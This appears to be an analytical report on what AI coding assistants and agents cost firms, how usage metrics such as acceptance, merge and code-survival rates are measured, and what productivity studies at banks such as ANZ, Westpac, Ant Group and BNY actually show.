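A licence costs the same however much a developer uses it, so a bank can budget by multiplying the price by the number of developers. Payment per token has no such limit, because the bill rises with use. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that the subsidised flat-rate plans are no longer open to large companies, which leaves them little choice but to pay per token.

Agents use so many tokens because the model rereads the files and the conversation so far at every step. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens. After 20 steps the model has read about 1 million tokens, and after 40 steps about 4 million. At $5 per million, the 20-step task costs about $5 and the 40-step task about $20. Suppliers give discounts for text the model has just read, so actual costs rise more slowly than this, but doubling the number of steps still more than doubles the cost. Spending was therefore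 bound to rise as agents became able to work for longer, even if the price of a token stayed the same.

Claude Code costs an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, according to Anthropic's customer guide, *Manage costs effectively*. The cost stays below $30 a day for 90% of users. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, reports that the published average was $6 some months earlier.

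Uber spent its full-year AI budget in four months. It then limited employees to $1,500 a month for each coding agent, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison finds the overrun unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could tell how popular agents would be. An employee who reached the cap on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the $330,000 median pay, by Willison's estimate. In October 2026, Accenture set a much lower limit of $29 a month per employee on Claude. Some employees had been spending as much as $1,000, according to Cox's *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (2026).

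These cases are not typical. 龙's *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实* reports that SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 companies and concluded that the press had badly exaggerated the problem. It cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The top 1% of Ramp's customers spend about $90,000 per employee a year on AI, but the median customer spends $136. That median includes firms with few programmers, so it is a poor guide to spending per developer. The $7,500 a month that Landymore quotes for the keenest firms also comes to $90,000 a year, which puts it level with Ramp's top 1%.

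A JPMorgan executive warned in June that some engineers were "spending more on tokens than their salary", yet Barnum called the bank's total token bill for the first half of the year "trivial". Both statements can be true if few engineers spend that much. If all 65,000 technologists spent $250 a month, the bill would be $195 million a year, or about 1% of a technology budget that Blake puts at close to $20 billion. If they all spent $2,000 a month, it would be nearly $1.6 billion, or 8%. Barnum expected "meaningful acceleration" in the second half.

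Hale (2026), in *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'*, reports that some forecasters expect AI coding costs to exceed developers' salaries by 2028. For a developer earning $120,000 a year, costs would have to rise fortyfold from $250 a month. Anthropic's average more than doubled by spring 2026 but was still $13 when Rojas wrote about it in October, so the forecast looks too high for the typical developer, although a few developers' AI costs already exceed their salaries.

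### Why did Microsoft drop Claude Code?

Microsoft began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in spring 2026, about six months after it had opened the tool to staff. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, treats the decision as a sign that AI can cost more than the people using it. The evidence for this is mixed. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back*, Microsoft's official reason was to consolidate on one tool, but sources told reporters that saving money before the financial year ended was a major reason. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI* reports that engineers in the division that builds Windows and Teams had until June 30, the last day of the financial year, to move to Copilot CLI.

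Microsoft kept using coding agents but replaced a competitor's with Copilot CLI, made by its subsidiary GitHub, even though Copilot CLI had fewer features and was less popular with its staff. Microsoft may still be paying Anthropic, because Copilot can run on Claude models. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, used it that way to help write their study. Few banks own an agent they could switch to, so they can learn little from the episode about whether an agent is worth its price. It does show that usage figures can reflect a purchasing decision. The researchers ended their data in April partly because engineers forced to switch would have looked like willing adopters of Copilot CLI.

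### When does an agent pay for itself?

If a developer costs a bank $160,000 a year, including taxes and overheads, and works 1,600 hours, each hour costs $100. If tokens are the only expense and the bank values a saved hour at $100, an agent that costs $13 a day, Anthropic's average, pays for itself once it saves about eight minutes a day.

| Monthly spending per developer | Where the figure comes from | Time the agent must save each month |
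|---|---|---|
| $29 | Accenture's cap (Cox) | 17 minutes |
| $150 to $250 | average for Claude Code (Anthropic) | 1.5 to 2.5 hours |
| $1,500 | Uber's cap for one tool (Bloomberg) | 15 hours |
| $2,000 | JPMorgan's cap for certain engineers (Blake) | 20 hours |

The average cost of an agent is easy to justify. Some BNY Mellon developers thought Copilot saved them no more than half an hour a week, but if an agent saved them the same, about 2.2 hours a month, that would roughly cover its average cost. Spending $2,000 a month is much harder to justify, because the agent has to save about 15% of the developer's working time.

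If a colleague spends ten extra minutes a day reviewing the agent's code, the daily time saving needed to break even rises from 8 minutes to 18, and the colleague's time costs more than the tokens. The bank also pays for security assessments, training and its own platform. At $5 million a year across 10,000 developers, those would add $500 per developer, which would take another five hours of saved time a year to recover.

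The calculation also assumes that the bank benefits from the time saved. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that their 24% rise in merged pull requests doesn't show whether the output is worth its cost. At $250 a month, the tokens add about 2% to the cost of this developer, so the extra pull requests would cover that expense even if each were worth a tenth as much as an ordinary one. At $2,000 a month, each would have to be worth nearly two-thirds as much as an ordinary one.

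Firms have tried to cut costs by steering people to cheaper models. 龙 describes a travel technology company that changed everyone's default from Anthropic's Opus model to the cheaper Sonnet, and a defence manufacturer that switched off Opus 4.8. This can easily backfire for coding. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, a cheaper model that saves $5 a day loses the bank money if its mistakes take more than three minutes a day to fix. A large American airline in the same account more sensibly ties spending to a project's expected revenue. For a project expected to bring in $10 million, the finance team might approve $1 million in total costs and let the project team decide how much of it to spend on tokens.

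## How do firms track what developers accept, edit and discard?

AI coding assistants automatically record much of what developers do with their output. For autocomplete, firms mostly track the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that developers accept, which was around a third at two companies with published figures. This rate overstates how much AI-written code lasts, because developers later delete or rewrite part of what they accept. It also doesn't suit agents, which edit files directly instead of offering suggestions one at a time. More useful measures for agents are how many of their pull requests reviewers merge and how much work people have to do on them first.

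### From suggestion to commit

When an assistant suggests code, the developer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing. A developer who keeps typing may have rejected the suggestion or may never have read it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) therefore counts a cancellation only when the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor.

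The acceptance rate can change a lot depending on whether a firm counts ignored suggestions. Suppose developers accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions, cancel 200 and ignore the other 500 by continuing to type. The rate is 30% if the firm counts every suggestion shown, but 60% if it counts only those that developers accepted or cancelled.

Some tools also record how long developers take to decide. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats a rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal. If a firm sees many of these, its tool may be interrupting people at bad moments, however good or bad the code is. Very fast acceptances are harder to interpret, because the developer may already have had the same code in mind.

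Developers often change a suggestion right after accepting it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) examined students' use of code completion and found 71 cases in which they accepted a suggestion by typing it out, at least in part. In 53 of these cases, the student modified the suggestion immediately. A log that counts only Tab presses would miss most of these acceptances and all the changes that followed.

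According to GitHub, Copilot's "lines added" metric counts lines that enter the editor. A developer can still delete them before the last step, the commit, which saves changes to the shared code. To find out which suggestions were committed, a firm has to match them against the stored code, which is harder once someone renames a variable or moves a line. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, has compared suggested code with the final version, but researchers at BNY Mellon couldn't even get reliable acceptance data.

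### The formulas and a worked example

Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 suggestions of three lines each. Developers accept 300 of them and commit all 900 lines, along with 2,700 lines they wrote themselves. A month later, 540 of the 900 lines are still there, unedited.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate by suggestion | suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
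| Acceptance rate by line | lines accepted ÷ lines suggested | 900 ÷ 3,000 = 30% |
| AI-written share of code | AI-written lines committed ÷ all lines committed | 900 ÷ 3,600 = 25% |
| Survival rate after a month | accepted lines still unedited ÷ lines accepted | 540 ÷ 900 = 60% |
| Share of suggested lines that last | accepted lines still unedited ÷ lines suggested | 540 ÷ 3,000 = 18% |

The two acceptance rates match here only because every suggestion is the same length. If a developer accepts five of ten one-line suggestions and rejects one 20-line suggestion, the rate is 45% by suggestion but 17% by line.

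Executives often quote the share of code written by AI. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, cite Google's figure of 75% of new code and argue that little can be learned from such figures about how the code holds up later. The share also depends on the unit of measurement. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* divides the number of characters the tool inserted by the total number written, so a long line counts for more than a short one.

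A survival rate, the share of the assistant's lines still in the code after a month, is hard to interpret without the same figure for lines that developers wrote themselves. A rate of 60% for the assistant looks poor if 80% of the developers' own lines lasted that long, but good if only half did.

### What firms have measured

At the online pharmacy 1mg, acceptance of code from the in-house assistant rose from 4.7% to 38% between March and August 2025. Kumar and colleagues studied the company for a year, but engineers had the code-writing tool for only the last six months. The March figure is weak because the tool had about ten users and generated only 3,000 lines that month, of which about 140 were accepted if the rate counts lines. The later months are more informative because acceptance stayed between 35% and 38% while output grew to 2.26 million lines a month. A separate breakdown by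 seniority gives an acceptance rate of 31.7%, or 141,873 of 447,783 lines.

Engineers at 1mg also copied code out of the chat window. The combined rate for accepted and copied code was 48.3%. Copilot counts a click on its Copy button as an acceptance but doesn't count Ctrl+C, so two developers who copy the same code can have different acceptance counts.

Developers at the software company ZoomInfo accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, according to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025).

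IBM's evidence comes from surveys. For *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 669 users of the company's own assistant in mid-2024, because privacy concerns ruled out telemetry. Only 2% to 4% said they used its output unmodified, depending on whether it was code, tests, documentation or explanations. Between 9% and 19% said they modified it first, and larger groups used it to learn something or get ideas. In the smaller survey by Vukovic and colleagues, from May 2025, many developers said they kept between a quarter and half of the generated code. The two results are compatible, because people can keep code after editing it, but both depend on developers' memory.

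The longest record of what developers do in their editors comes from JetBrains, which makes several popular ones. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed 152 million logged actions from 800 developers between October 2022 and October 2024. Half of them had used JetBrains' AI Assistant every month since at least April 2024, and the other half had never used it. The number of characters typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month among the AI users and by 75 among the others. Monthly deletions grew by 102 each month among the AI users and by 7.6 among the others. The AI users therefore added about 17 deletions for every 100 extra characters, compared with 10 for the others.

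This fits with AI users writing more and throwing more away, but it doesn't prove that the assistant was the reason. The researchers chose the AI users by what they did at the end of the period, so they may have picked people whose workload was growing anyway. Some "non-users" may also have used ChatGPT or Copilot. The study is more convincing on how little developers notice. In an accompanying survey of 62 people who used AI tools, half saw no change in how often they edited their code.

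Sergeyuk and colleagues also cite a study by Sahoo and colleagues that measured rework directly. Developers later deleted 18.2% of the AI-suggested code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 6.6%. At those rates, if developers accepted 33% of suggested code, they would keep about 25% of it without deleting or heavily rewriting it later.

### How long does merged code last?

Most research on how long code survives uses open-source projects, where anyone can inspect later changes. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines added by agents and people to 215 projects. By the end of 2025, at least five months after the code was merged, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's, with every pull request counting equally. Within the same project, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a person's to be changed at any given moment.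 This is evidence against the worry that agents write disposable code.

The result depends on the method, however. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same projects. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in almost all of them. Code from Devin, which works unattended, was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. The second approach is sounder because a single commit that reorganises a folder can alter 2,000 lines, which is closer to one change than to 2,000 independent ones.

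Copied code can distort the comparison even more. Developers often store other people's libraries inside a project and later replace them whole. About a third of the human lines were in folders of copied or automatically generated code, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. When Rahman and colleagues included those folders and counted every line equally, the share of human lines that were later changed rose from 30% to 50%, while the agents' share stayed at 23%. A bank that didn't exclude such folders could conclude that its agents' code was far more durable than its developers'.

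The measurement period also matters. Within 14 days of merging, later commits had changed 8.3% of the supervised agents' lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of those written by humans. These studies also measure from merging, after reviewers have removed the worst code, so their figures aren't comparable with a survival rate measured from when a developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion.

How long code survives is also an imperfect measure of its quality. A bank may rewrite a correct line because it has raised a fee, or leave an error in place for years because the code applies only to a rare kind of account. In a study of 182 projects, Xia and Miller found that later commits replaced agents' and people's code at similar overall rates, but that the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' code. Rahman and colleagues found that this result depends on how researchers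 sort commits by purpose. A bank could reduce that uncertainty by linking each fix to its ticket.

### Why acceptance rates don't suit agents

An agent can discard several drafts before the developer sees anything. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) sampled Copilot's records from June 2026 and found 761 million calls to a language model in 13 million sessions, or about 59 per session. Users gave instructions only occasionally, and each one set off a long run of model calls and tool use. Counting every call as a suggestion would include drafts the agent had discarded, but if a firm counted only finished changes, a single acceptance could cover 400 lines.

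Copilot's line counts make the problem worse because lines added include agents' edits but lines suggested do not. In the worked example, an agent that wrote 4,000 lines would bring the total added to 4,900, and dividing that by the 3,000 lines suggested gives an "acceptance rate" of 163%. GitHub says the charts on Copilot's dashboard also leave out its command-line agent, so a team that moves to that agent can look as if it has stopped using AI.

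Pull requests are a better unit because somebody has to accept or reject them. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* lists counts of pull requests created and merged, and the median time to merge. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) provides much more detail. It covers 932,791 pull requests by five agents and, for 33,596 of them, includes reviewers' verdicts, comments and every commit. Banks usually hold the same kinds of records for their own code.

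Two measures cover most of what a firm needs to know:

- Merge rate = pull requests merged ÷ (pull requests merged + pull requests closed without merging)
- Rework rate = merged pull requests that a person had to change ÷ all merged pull requests

### The .NET runtime project

Microsoft has published an unusually detailed account of both measures for its .NET runtime, the software that runs programs written in C# and related languages, including some financial systems. *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026) describes 878 pull requests by Copilot's unattended agent between May 2025 and March 2026. Maintainers merged 535, closed 253 and had yet to decide on 90.

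| | Agent's pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 878 | 4,493 |
| Merged | 535 | 3,585 |
| Merge rate | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| Merged requests to which someone other than the author added commits | 52.3% | 10.3% |
| Median number of comments on merged requests | 10 | 7 |
| Merged requests later reversed | 0.6% | 0.8% (includes other bots) |

The merge rate understates the agent's usefulness in one respect. Toub used a language model to sort the closed requests, and it classified 112 of them as drafts that expired because nobody had dealt with them within 30 days. Without those, the merge rate would be 79%. Only 41 requests took the wrong approach. Some unmerged requests were still useful, such as one that tested an optimisation and showed that it wasn't worth having.

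In another respect, the merge rate overstates the agent's success. People had added their own commits to just over half of the merged requests. Only 158 were merged with no further changes after the first human comment, about 20% of all the requests that the maintainers had decided on. Both the two-thirds merge rate and the 20% figure describe the project fairly, but a bank would plan for very different amounts of review depending on which it used.

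The table also cannot show whether the agent is better or worse than a person, because maintainers gave the agent smaller, better-defined tasks and kept the difficult ones. The choice of task matters a great deal, since the agent's merge rate was 85% for removing old code but 55% for making code faster. Xia and Miller cite research by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged more than 80% of Claude Code's pull requests, but it would be unwise to rank the two agents on these figures because their tasks may also have differed.

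The merge rate was 38% before the team gave the agent build instructions and access to the files it needed, and 69% afterwards. Toub's main lesson is that preparation matters more than the model. Preparation surely helped, since an agent that can't compile its code will do worse. But the team opened only 24 agent requests in the first month, and over the next ten months it also got better models and learned which tasks to assign, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from preparation.

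The measures also leave out reviewers' time. Toub once spent a few spare hours on a flight opening nine pull requests from a phone, and estimates that colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes to review each one carefully, or between five and nine hours in total.

### Does a high acceptance rate mean anything?

GitHub tells customers that a high acceptance rate indicates suggestions are "relevant and useful". The rate is a reasonable sign of relevance, but developers can accept code that is wrong. An accepted suggestion that sets the wrong threshold for a fee raises the rate as much as a correct one.

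Older evidence suggests that acceptance reflects how productive people feel. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler et al., 2022) compared usage data from Copilot's autocomplete with developers' survey answers. To the researchers' surprise, reported productivity was more closely related to the acceptance rate than to how much of the accepted code persisted. They explained that a suggestion can move the work forward even if the developer then rewrites it. This is consistent with the experience of IBM's users, who often took ideas from output they didn't keep. Alternatively, people who like the tool may both accept more suggestions and rate themselves as more productive. The finding supports using acceptance as a rough sign of whether developers welcome autocomplete, but a bank can't use it to determine how much time the tool saves.

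Any of these numbers becomes less useful once managers reward it, as happened with token counts at Meta. A developer can raise an acceptance rate by accepting everything and deleting the bad parts afterwards. A supplier can raise it by withholding suggestions that developers will probably refuse, which may improve the tool or may just hide some useful suggestions.

Merge rates can be manipulated too, because they exclude pull requests that are still open. If the .NET team had left open 100 of the 253 requests it closed without merging, the agent's merge rate would have been 78% instead of 68%, with no change in its work. A target for code survival would do the most harm in a bank, because it would give developers a reason to leave faulty AI-written code alone.

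### Team totals or individual records?

Copilot's usage data can identify individuals. In March 2026, GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active Copilot coding agent users* (2026) announced a marker showing which users had given work to the unattended agent. About two weeks later, GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now aggregate Copilot cloud agent active user counts* (2026) announced daily, weekly and monthly totals of these users, so firms that only want to track adoption no longer have to process data about each person.

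Editor logs can be much more intrusive than that. The software in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* recorded 35 kinds of activity every minute, including typing speed, and used a language model to infer whether the developer was writing code or debugging. The researchers anonymised the logs. A manager with named logs could see how fast each developer typed on a given afternoon, but typing speed is a poor guide to anyone's work because good developers spend a lot of time reading and thinking.

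Kumar and colleagues did not tell 1mg's engineers they were being observed, because people behave differently when they know. Secrecy helps the measurement but is a bad way to earn staff's trust. IBM's researchers used no telemetry. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a legal say over technology that can monitor staff, so a bank with developers there can't decide alone how to track them.

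Developers also have reason to worry about what managers will do with the figures. One tester at IBM told Weisz and colleagues that management expected more work in each planning period because the team had the assistant. Another user avoided the assistant's code because having it in a pull request would be "so embarrassing". If staff expect to be judged on their usage figures, some will use the tool for show and others will hide their use of it, making the data less reliable.

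One reason to report by team is accuracy. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that acceptance was linked to the project's past acceptance rate as well as the developer's, and to the age of the editing software. In the .NET project, individual merge rates ranged from the low 30s to the low 80s in percent, but Toub found that this depended more on the tasks people assigned than on their experience with the agent. Chance adds to the spread. If several developers each give an agent ten tasks with a 68% chance of success, some will have five merged and others nine through luck alone. Team totals contain more data and are enough to decide whether to renew a licence or where to offer training.

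Bank auditors do need some individual records, because team totals can't show an examiner who wrote or approved a faulty change. The bank's audit records serve that purpose, and an examiner rarely needs to know how many suggestions the author dismissed that month. A bank can keep names on commits and approvals, restrict who may search them, and give managers only team figures. The teams have to be large enough to keep individuals from being identified, since in a group of three a manager can often work out whose activity changed the total.

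Review times are a harder case because they record individual behaviour. But if a reviewer approves 400 lines of an agent's code after 20 seconds, the timing is good evidence that they didn't read it. Auditors have a fair claim to that information, and the bank should tell reviewers in advance that it records review times.

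## What have studies inside financial firms found?

Studies inside financial firms have mostly found that AI coding assistants help, though the evidence supports more modest claims than the headlines make. Engineers at ANZ solved short puzzles in 42% less time with Copilot. At Ant Group, programmers with an assistant wrote far more code than similar colleagues without one, but the company did not assign access at random. Most developers who answered a survey at BNY liked Copilot, but most thought it saved them less than an hour a week. None of these studies covers coding agents, and nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of agents at a bank, insurer or payment company.

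### ANZ's coding puzzles

*The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-week experiment from June and July 2023. More than 100 of the bank's roughly 5,000 engineers volunteered. After two weeks of preparation, they spent two weeks trying Copilot on suggested uses and answering surveys. In the next week, the researchers randomly split them in half and gave everyone the same six Python problems. One half could use Copilot, while the other had to switch it off but could search the web. A week later the halves swapped, and everyone got six new problems.

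Swapping is a good design because it compares each engineer's work with Copilot to the same engineer's work without it. If the fastest programmers happen to start with Copilot, they lose it a week later, so their speed counts toward both conditions. Half of the engineers tackle each set of problems with Copilot and half without, so an unusually hard set also affects both conditions.

These advantages depend on people taking part in both weeks, and many didn't. The researchers received 200 answers, but would have received more than 1,200 if every volunteer had attempted all 12 problems. They removed six duplicates and 22 attempts in which the engineer couldn't solve the problem, which left 90 answers with Copilot and 82 without.

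The engineers reported their own times. They took an average of 30.98 minutes per problem without Copilot and 17.86 minutes with it:

(30.98 − 17.86) ÷ 30.98 = 13.12 ÷ 30.98 = 42%

The 42% improvement in productivity that Chatterjee and colleagues report is a reduction in the average time per problem. An engineer working at the faster pace solves 73% more problems an hour (30.98 ÷ 17.86 = 1.73), so the 42% figure isn't comparable with a gain in output, such as the 24% rise in merged pull requests at Microsoft. A few very long attempts also raise both averages. The median time fell by half, from 20 minutes to 10.

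The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check that luck hadn't produced the difference. The test takes pairs of results with and without Copilot, ranks the differences by size, and adds up the ranks of those that went against Copilot. The time test had 22 pairs, presumably one for each engineer who had solved problems under both conditions. The ranks of 22 pairs add up to 253, so the sum would be about 126 if Copilot had no effect, but it was 26.

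| Measure | Pairs | Result with Copilot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per problem | 22 | less time | 0.001 |
| Share of unit tests passed | 17 | 12.86% higher | 0.060 |
| Bugs | 17 | fewer | 0.033 |
| Code smells (signs of poor structure) | 17 | fewer | 0.007 |
| Security vulnerabilities | too few to test | one non-zero result | none |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to Copilot if the tool made no difference. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. The time saving is very unlikely to be luck, but the gain in unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) falls just short of significance.

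The result for bugs is weak. All the differences favored Copilot, so if all 17 pairs had differed, the p-value would have been far below 0.001. The actual value of 0.033 suggests that only four or five pairs differed. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that code written with Copilot is less likely to break in production, but four or five pairs of puzzle answers can't support that, and the researchers themselves acknowledge that the programs were too short for the scan to measure bugs properly.

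Security was even harder to test. One problem asked for a function that stores passwords safely, and another for a program that checks commands before it runs them. Some participants found the password problem difficult, and fewer attempted it. Only one result was non-zero, so the experiment can't show whether Copilot makes code safer or more dangerous. The researchers remarked that Copilot didn't introduce any major security issues, but the programs they tested were very short.

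The main weakness of the time result is that engineers timed themselves and knew when they were using Copilot. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that any under-reporting would affect the times with and without Copilot equally. That is reasonable if engineers forgot to record some of their time, but a volunteer who likes Copilot may round the time down with it and up without it. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI assistants and developers' productivity, found that perceived gains tend to be more positive than objective, statistically tested ones. Dropping the unsolved attempts could also distort the averages. If an engineer struggled with Copilot's suggestions for an hour and gave up, the 17.86-minute average doesn't include that hour.

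The paper is also inconsistent about who gained most. The text says "Expert" Python programmers did, but the table shows a 52% time saving for beginners, 42% for intermediate programmers and 40% for advanced ones. The table combines experts with advanced programmers, and experts supplied only 11 of the 172 answers. The text may be referring to minutes saved, since advanced programmers saved the most, 16 per problem compared with 10 for beginners. They had more time to save because they took twice as long as beginners without Copilot, which is strange if the self-ratings measured skill. Perhaps beginners finished only the easier problems. The experiment is a poor guide to which of a bank's engineers will benefit most.

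### From exercises to daily work

Another Australian bank, Westpac, got a similar result in 2023. It randomly divided 60 developers into four groups and gave them the same challenges, according to Information Age's *Westpac says AI boosted coding productivity*. Three groups used AI tools from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, and one coded by hand. The average productivity gain across the tools was 46%. Westpac's *How AI will shape the future of banking* (2023) adds that the code was as good or better. If the groups were the same size, only 15 people coded by hand for the comparison. The bank's chief technology officer, David Walker, described the experiment in a LinkedIn post, which gives much less detail than ANZ's paper.

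Westpac's later results are more useful. FST Media's *Westpac buddies up engineers with GenAI partner* (2023) reports that Walker put the "real-world" gain at 20% later in 2023, when around 150 engineers were using AI tools. Finextra's *How Westpac is using Generative AI to speed up software development* reports 22% more lines of code when more than 800 engineers were using them. The bank may have measured different things each time, so these numbers don't prove that the gain fell by half. But one would expect a smaller gain in daily work, because real tickets are rarely as clear as an exercise.

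ANZ's engineers were also less enthusiastic about Copilot in ordinary use than on the puzzles. In surveys from the first two weeks of testing, the typical participant found its suggestions "somewhat helpful" and thought the same code would take "a bit more time" without it. Such mild praise suggests that Copilot did not halve the time needed for all their work.

ANZ then found that the benefits varied as more people got the tool. iTnews' *ANZ examines uneven benefits from AI-augmented coding* reports that the bank had expanded access beyond an enthusiastic trial group of 150 engineers and was offering training to help different teams get more from it. Tim Hogarth, the chief technology officer and a co-author of the ANZ paper, said the bank hadn't settled on a way to measure the tool's "collective value".

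A bank that applies its pilot's average gain to all its engineers will therefore probably overestimate the benefit. Suppose the 150 enthusiasts in a pilot gain 20% and the next 850 engineers gain 5%. The average gain is then about 7%, but a business case based on the pilot would assume 20%, nearly three times as much.

### Ant Group's extra lines of code

The Ant Group study has the advantage of measuring everyday work. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined CodeFuse, a language model for programmers that Ant introduced in September 2023. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published the paper, and one of the four authors works for Ant. The researchers counted the lines of code each programmer produced in seven two-week periods: three before CodeFuse was introduced, one during its introduction and three afterwards.

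The study compared 335 programmers in two departments that had CodeFuse with 884 in other departments whom Ant hadn't told about it. Ant did not assign the tool at random. If the two departments were preparing for a big release that autumn, for example, their output would have risen without any AI. The paper's subtitle calls the study a "field experiment", but Gambacorta (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the economy*, more accurately calls it a "quasi-experiment".

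The researchers used matching to try to make the groups comparable. From each programmer's earlier output, job level and years of experience, they estimated how likely that programmer was to be in the group with CodeFuse. They matched each CodeFuse user with one or more programmers outside the group who had almost the same estimated probability, then used difference-in-differences to compare how much the two groups' output changed. Matching can adjust for differences in those three characteristics, but it can't correct for a department's deadline, which none of them captures.

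The study estimates that CodeFuse increased the lines of code by 55%, and that the effect stayed fairly stable for six weeks. It compares this with a 56% gain in a trial of Copilot by Peng and colleagues, although that trial timed people on one task and didn't count lines.

The paper's raw averages, before any matching, show a similar gap. They are in natural logarithms, where equal differences mean equal percentage changes. The last column below converts them from logarithms.

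| Group | Before | After | Change in logs | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CodeFuse | 6.46 | 6.79 | +0.33 | +39% |
| Without CodeFuse | 6.44 | 6.24 | −0.20 | −18% |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 70% |

The paper's text swaps the two groups, so programmers without CodeFuse appear to have improved and those with it appear to have got worse. The table must be right, because otherwise the tool would have reduced output. Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the fall to a week-long public holiday in October. That would have affected both groups, and difference-in-differences removes a shared fall.

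They also treat the gap of 0.53 in logs as 53%, but the exact figure is e^0.53 − 1, or 70%. Reading logs as percentages works only for small changes, such as 0.05, which is 5.1%. The main estimate of 55% seems to come from the same shortcut, in which case it should be 73%.

The larger figure isn't firmer evidence, however, because averages of logs are very sensitive to people who write almost nothing. The lowest value in each group is 0, probably from programmers who wrote no code in a particular fortnight. Suppose 27 of the 335 CodeFuse users wrote 700 lines each fortnight when they would otherwise have written none, and nobody else changed. The group's average log would rise by 0.53, as much as the whole effect, but its total output would rise by less than 10%. Something like this may have happened, because after CodeFuse arrived, the spread in output narrowed among its users and barely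 changed among the others, as it would if fewer users were idle. CodeFuse might have got those people coding, or they might have started new projects.

Only part of the gain came directly from the tool. Code that CodeFuse wrote and programmers accepted added between 11% and 18% to output, depending on whether the researchers counted lines or words. That is between a fifth and a third of the reported 55%. Gambacorta and colleagues think the rest came from time that CodeFuse freed up for other programming. This is possible, but a busy autumn in the two departments would have produced the same pattern. Even the accepted code isn't all extra output, because programmers might have written some of it themselves.

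Programmers accepted between 15% and 20% of CodeFuse's suggestions, compared with about a third at other firms, though the definitions of acceptance differ. Ant counted a suggestion as accepted only if the programmer changed less than half of it. The acceptance rate was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower for complex tasks, which needed several lines of instructions, than for simple ones.

Experience made much more difference to how often people used the tool. Over eight weeks, programmers with less than two years' experience made around 900 requests each, while those with more than five years made about 450. Programmers with up to a year's experience produced 67% more code, by the paper's estimate. For everyone else, whom the researchers call senior, the gain was not statistically significant. According to the paper's text, senior programmers used AI about 70% less than juniors, but the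 coefficient in its table, −0.643 in logs, works out at 47% less.

Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that senior programmers gained less from CodeFuse because they used it less, since they accepted a similar share of its suggestions as juniors did. But programmers choose when to use the tool, and senior ones may use it only for the routine jobs it does well. They might accept far fewer suggestions if a manager required them to use it more. So a bank can't assume that making senior staff use the tool more would bring them the same gains as juniors.

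The researchers also measured reading time, from when a suggestion appeared to when the programmer accepted or rejected it, adjusted for length. They found no clear difference by experience and concluded that senior programmers pay close attention to the model's suggestions. The evidence for this is poor, because the estimated difference was 39 units with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 181, so senior programmers could have been much slower or much faster readers. Even identical times wouldn't show close attention, because both groups might have been skimming or doing something else, such as answering email.

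### What BNY's developers reported

BNY's evidence consists of engineers' opinions. Around 8,000 engineers completed a survey on their working lives, and 2,989 of them answered questions about Copilot (Chen and colleagues give the number as 2,898 elsewhere in the paper). Most reported that Copilot saved them less than an hour a week. According to the firm that supplied the survey, this was well below the average at companies of similar size.

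The correlation of 0.34 between satisfaction and time saved is weak. Differences in reported time savings account for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction (0.34 squared). Besides the hundreds of developers who loved Copilot but saved little time, more than 100 thought it saved them over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied.

Engineers could skip the Copilot questions, and those who had tried it once and forgotten about it probably skipped them. Satisfaction among all licence holders may therefore be lower than the 86% among those who answered. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether BNY produces more software with Copilot. It does provide a large sample of bank developers doing their normal jobs, most of whom noticed only a modest benefit.

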